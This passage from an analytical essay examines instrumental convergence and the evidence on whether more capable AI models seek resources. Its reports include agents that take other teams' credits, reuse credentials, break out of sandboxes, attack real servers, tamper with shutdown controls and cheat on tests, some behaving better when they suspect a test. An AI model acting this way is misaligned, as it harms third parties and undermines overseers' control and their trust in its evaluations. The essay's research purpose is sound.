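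Turner and colleagues generalise this. Roughly, suppose the lasting outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single permanent state, so agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, it is best not to run into a ghost under most possible goals, even ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

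The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a fully known world with a finite number of states, which no real AI system does. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues expect optimal agents to often gather resources at others' expense, but they present this as a conjecture.

### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

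Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

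Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem as evidence for the last claim. One is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent could resist being switched off without trying to take over the world. Having more power, in the theorem's sense, only means that an agent is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of many connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states and the building has two rooms, a Dreamland state will have the highest reward for 20 of every 22 goals. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either we can prevent the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all 20 states as much the same, in which case counting states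 was never a good way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

This objection is convincing because the number of states in an environment depends partly on how finely we divide it, and an agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on that. To estimate how likely an AI system is to avoid shutdown, we also need to know which differences between states matter for its goals.

The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her cross the road, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to harm her. Likewise, we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting the possible goals that favour power.

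Thorstad is less convincing about what training will produce. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about how an AI agent would act over a long task, where taking extra access might look like a small and reasonable step. Tests of how models behave are more informative about this.

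Another critic, Dmitri Gallow, accepts that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work that we can't predict harmful power-seeking without assuming more about AI systems' goals.

### A partial defence

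In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He considers an agent that maximises the expected value of its goals, and assumes that we know almost nothing about those goals.

If one choice gives this agent every option that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to take the first. If the first choice extends the agent's options in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Gallow had objected that such results are trivial, since gaining an ability without giving anything up can't be a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results still explain why survival, information and resources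 are useful to so many agents.

But real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then always predict what an unknown agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of control:

| Type of control | Resulting chances | Value to an agent that likes every outcome except one | Value to an agent that likes only one outcome |
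|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 1/3 for each of the other three | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour any one outcome | 1/2 for that one, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

We can't say which choice an agent would see as giving it more useful power unless we know whether it is easy or hard to please. An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please wants to favour the one outcome it likes.

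Instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking more strongly when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. The prediction is weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. How well it applies to AI therefore depends partly on how capable AI systems become relative to everyone else.

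Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. He doesn't claim that AI will have random goals, or that aligning it with human values will be difficult.

### Whether real AI systems pursue goals this way

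Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because it assumes that an agent pursues one fixed goal at all costs. He argues that language models generate plausible next steps, guided by the many values in their training texts. In his view, a model asked to make more paperclips wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that step plausible.

Heylighen also argues that no agent could plan for every possible obstacle. A chess game of 60 moves with 30 options each has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. But chess programs beat the best human players without examining all of them. Similarly, an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that money or access would help with many of them. Heylighen's first point is more important, because a system with many competing values may stop well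 short of what it would do if it pursued only one of them.

### Whether animals can test instrumental convergence

The animal record is little evidence for or against instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about what is useful to an agent with a goal, whether or not the agent evolved. Ants show that a species can take over large areas without planning to, but this doesn't mean that planning agents would refrain. An intelligent animal can also live without seeking rank, as orangutans do, but that would count against the thesis only if rank would have helped them get what they wanted, which the animal record doesn't show.

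To test the thesis in animals, biologists would need to find species that work out for themselves that spare resources are useful and then take more than their inherited drives would lead them to. Alpine marmots in more complex groups defend more land per animal, but natural selection could have favoured that behaviour without any marmot understanding the benefit.

Humans are a better example. Money is too recent for people to have evolved a specific drive for it, yet people with very different aims pursue it because it is useful for most of those aims. This supports the idea that agents can come to want something as a means to other ends. But people also have evolved desires for food, comfort and status, which money helps to satisfy, and as Thorstad points out, very few people would do whatever it takes to get more of it. We can't infer even from humans what an agent with none of those desires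 would do, or where it would stop.

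## Whether more capable AI models seek resources more

Researchers can test directly whether more capable AI models seek more resources by giving models of different capability the same tasks and recording what resources each one takes. The few such tests have found little resource-seeking and no consistent increase with capability. Much more evidence exists on cheating and escapes from test environments, but these are only indirect signs of resource-seeking.

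### What counts as resource-seeking

Suppose a company gives an AI agent $100 to speed up a slow website. If the agent spends the $100 on servers, it is doing the task. If it edits the speed test so that the website passes, it is cheating, but it gains nothing it could use elsewhere. If it finds another way to download a program the company has blocked, it is working around a restriction. It would be seeking resources if it took another team's money when $100 was enough, or kept an administrator password after finishing the work.

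The same action can be both cheating and resource-seeking. An agent that breaks into a server to copy test answers has cheated, and it has also gained access it didn't need. To measure resource-seeking, researchers have to record what resources the agent took and whether it could have finished the task without those resources.

### Tests of several models

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. Each model attempted the same ten tasks, such as creating a user account with limited rights, ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 runs. Every task had a legitimate solution, but extra access could look useful. An AI judge looked for power-seeking, which the researchers defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs.

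The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accounted for about 22 of the 40. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, because it often started on later tasks that nobody had assigned yet.

The judge scored resource acquisition separately. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score (0.037), although it completed only 20–38% of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (75–81%) and scored 0.008. These scores are uncorrected and hard to interpret. A model that the researchers explicitly told to seek power scored only 0.074, so GPT-5 mini's score may not be as small as it looks.

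A model that gives up early has little chance to misbehave. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. Across all models, the judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Persistence similarly complicated the comparisons of squirrels.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one, a model short of cloud-computing credits could take some from another team without approval. In another, it could run a job on a more powerful account it had not been assigned. Other shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls.

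Together, the ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some runs in which the rules allowed it. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 29 of its 168 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks, including the credits task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Four others, including the task with the unassigned account, accounted for the remaining 13.

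When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official route was open and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. The lower figure is closer to a rate of resource-seeking, because a model with no other way to finish is disobeying its instructions but isn't taking more than the task requires. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and the official route was blocked, it took another team's credits. GPT-5.5 had the same transfer tool but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

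When the rules allowed the shortcut, models also took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This fits only a weak form of instrumental convergence, since the models were pursuing a task someone had given them. Both benchmarks used short tasks, in which stockpiling money or access would bring little benefit.

### Documented cases

*RSIGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 took computing resources outside its fixed budget for AI research. The agent found the credentials for its own model and used them to send prohibited requests to other models without drawing on that budget. It checked its balance before and after, so this was probably not an accident. A monitoring agent reported it, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06. We can't tell how much the agent would have used if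 nobody had stopped it.

The largest known incident is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained the equivalent of administrator access to several groups of machines.

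That is far more access than the test required, but investigators disagree about the purpose. *Deviant Machines* sets out three accounts:

- Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that most joined out of curiosity about the scoring program, hoping to trick it.
- OpenAI reported that most already had the right answer but believed that the scoring program also required a particular method.

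In all three accounts, the agents were concerned with the test's scoring. None suggests that they wanted servers for some further purpose.

Anthropic has reported similar incidents on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems, after a mistake left a supposedly offline test connected to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic maintains that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises", though it is assessing its own product. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

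A weaker model with the same inclinations would probably have failed to get into these systems. Serious incidents could therefore become more common as models improve, even if models become no more inclined to take what isn't theirs.

### Cheating and sandbox escapes

Cheating might be a reasonable stand-in for resource-seeking, since scores for cheating and resource acquisition correlate at about 0.77 across the seven models that Azarm and colleagues tested. But cheating and overall power-seeking correlate at about −0.2, and seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

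The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

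Capability alone does not explain which models cheat most. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, and the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in training are a better explanation, because developers choose which behaviour to reward and which to correct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports this explanation. Every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, but cheating showed no clear trend with capability.

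Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. A model's cheating rate therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test, and models could rank differently under other instructions.

Sandbox tests come closer to measuring resource-seeking, because the agent has something it could take. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

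*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures that probably come from the same test. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 did this no more often than Opus 5.5 even though it is better at hacking. It rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

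OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Newer models therefore do not consistently behave better or worse than older ones.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic has published little about whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

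Test awareness could fully explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it never misused anything when it suspected a test, and otherwise behaved exactly as Mythos 5 had. If it suspected a test in only 43% of scenarios, its rate would be 57% of 39%, or about 22%. Suspicion that frequent is possible, because a sandbox with an obvious weakness may look more like a test than a typical audit does. So the fall is decent evidence that training changed the model's behaviour, but we can't be sure how much of the change would carry over to real work.

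### The "hot mess" theory

Accumulating resources over a long period requires some consistency in behaviour. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If the theory is right, more capable AI systems might be better at getting resources but less likely to pursue them steadily.

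The essay's evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the survey measured people's impressions. An ant may seem coherent because we see little of what it does, whereas we know a lot about the contradictions of famous people and large companies. Uneven observation also distorts records of innovation in birds.

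Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error.

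The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more coherent than smaller models and possibly less so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause unpredictable accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

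This conclusion is too strong, because incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a weak model has an error of 0.20, half of it variance, and a strong model has an error of 0.05, four-fifths of it variance. The strong model has higher incoherence (80% versus 50%) but lower variance (0.04 versus 0.10), so its answers are more consistent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection and points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent by this measure.

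The experiments also used tasks with known right answers and gave the models no resources to collect. Hägele and colleagues accept that consistent errors could become the main kind if developers trained models on badly chosen objectives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in coordination for days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make AI behaviour incoherent.

### The same faults as the animal record

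Comparing close relatives made the bird evidence more convincing, so each row below compares two models from the same developer. The percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Less capable model | More capable model | What the test counted | Less capable | More capable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | Power-seeking | 0.3% | 1.5% | Azarm and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Power-seeking | 0.8% | 5.6% | Azarm and colleagues |
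| Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4 | Power-seeking | 0% | 0.8% | Azarm and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Taking a shortcut | 17.3% | 16.7% | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues |
| Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 | Using things from outside a sandbox | 3.3% | 3.1% | Pogorelec |
| Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 | Using things from outside a sandbox | 39% | 3.1% | Pogorelec |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulations | Lower | Higher | AISI |

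The more capable model did worse in four rows, about the same in two and much better in one. Three of those four rows come from one benchmark and rest on very few cases, such as six for GPT-5.2 and one for GPT-5 mini. In that benchmark's separate scores for resource acquisition, the more capable model scored lower in two of the three pairs.

Researchers also have few independent model families to compare. The ten models in *Instrumental Choices* come from at most seven developers, and the two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases. Even models from different developers are similar, because they learn from similar text by similar methods. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger models are becoming more alike. AI researchers have no equivalent of the evolutionary tree that biologists can use to correct for relatedness.

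The developers with the most money tend to build the most capable models, and they can probably spend more on making them behave well. That could hide a tendency for capability to increase resource-seeking, much as the number of birds released could distort the link between brain size and establishment. Released models are also a filtered sample. Anthropic, for example, runs its sandbox test before deployment to decide which behaviours to address.

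AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun the same model with only one condition changed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this to separate the effect of a shortcut's usefulness from the effect of permission. None of these tests of resource-taking isolated the effect of capability, which would require training models of several sizes in the same way and giving them all the same chances to take money, access or computing power.
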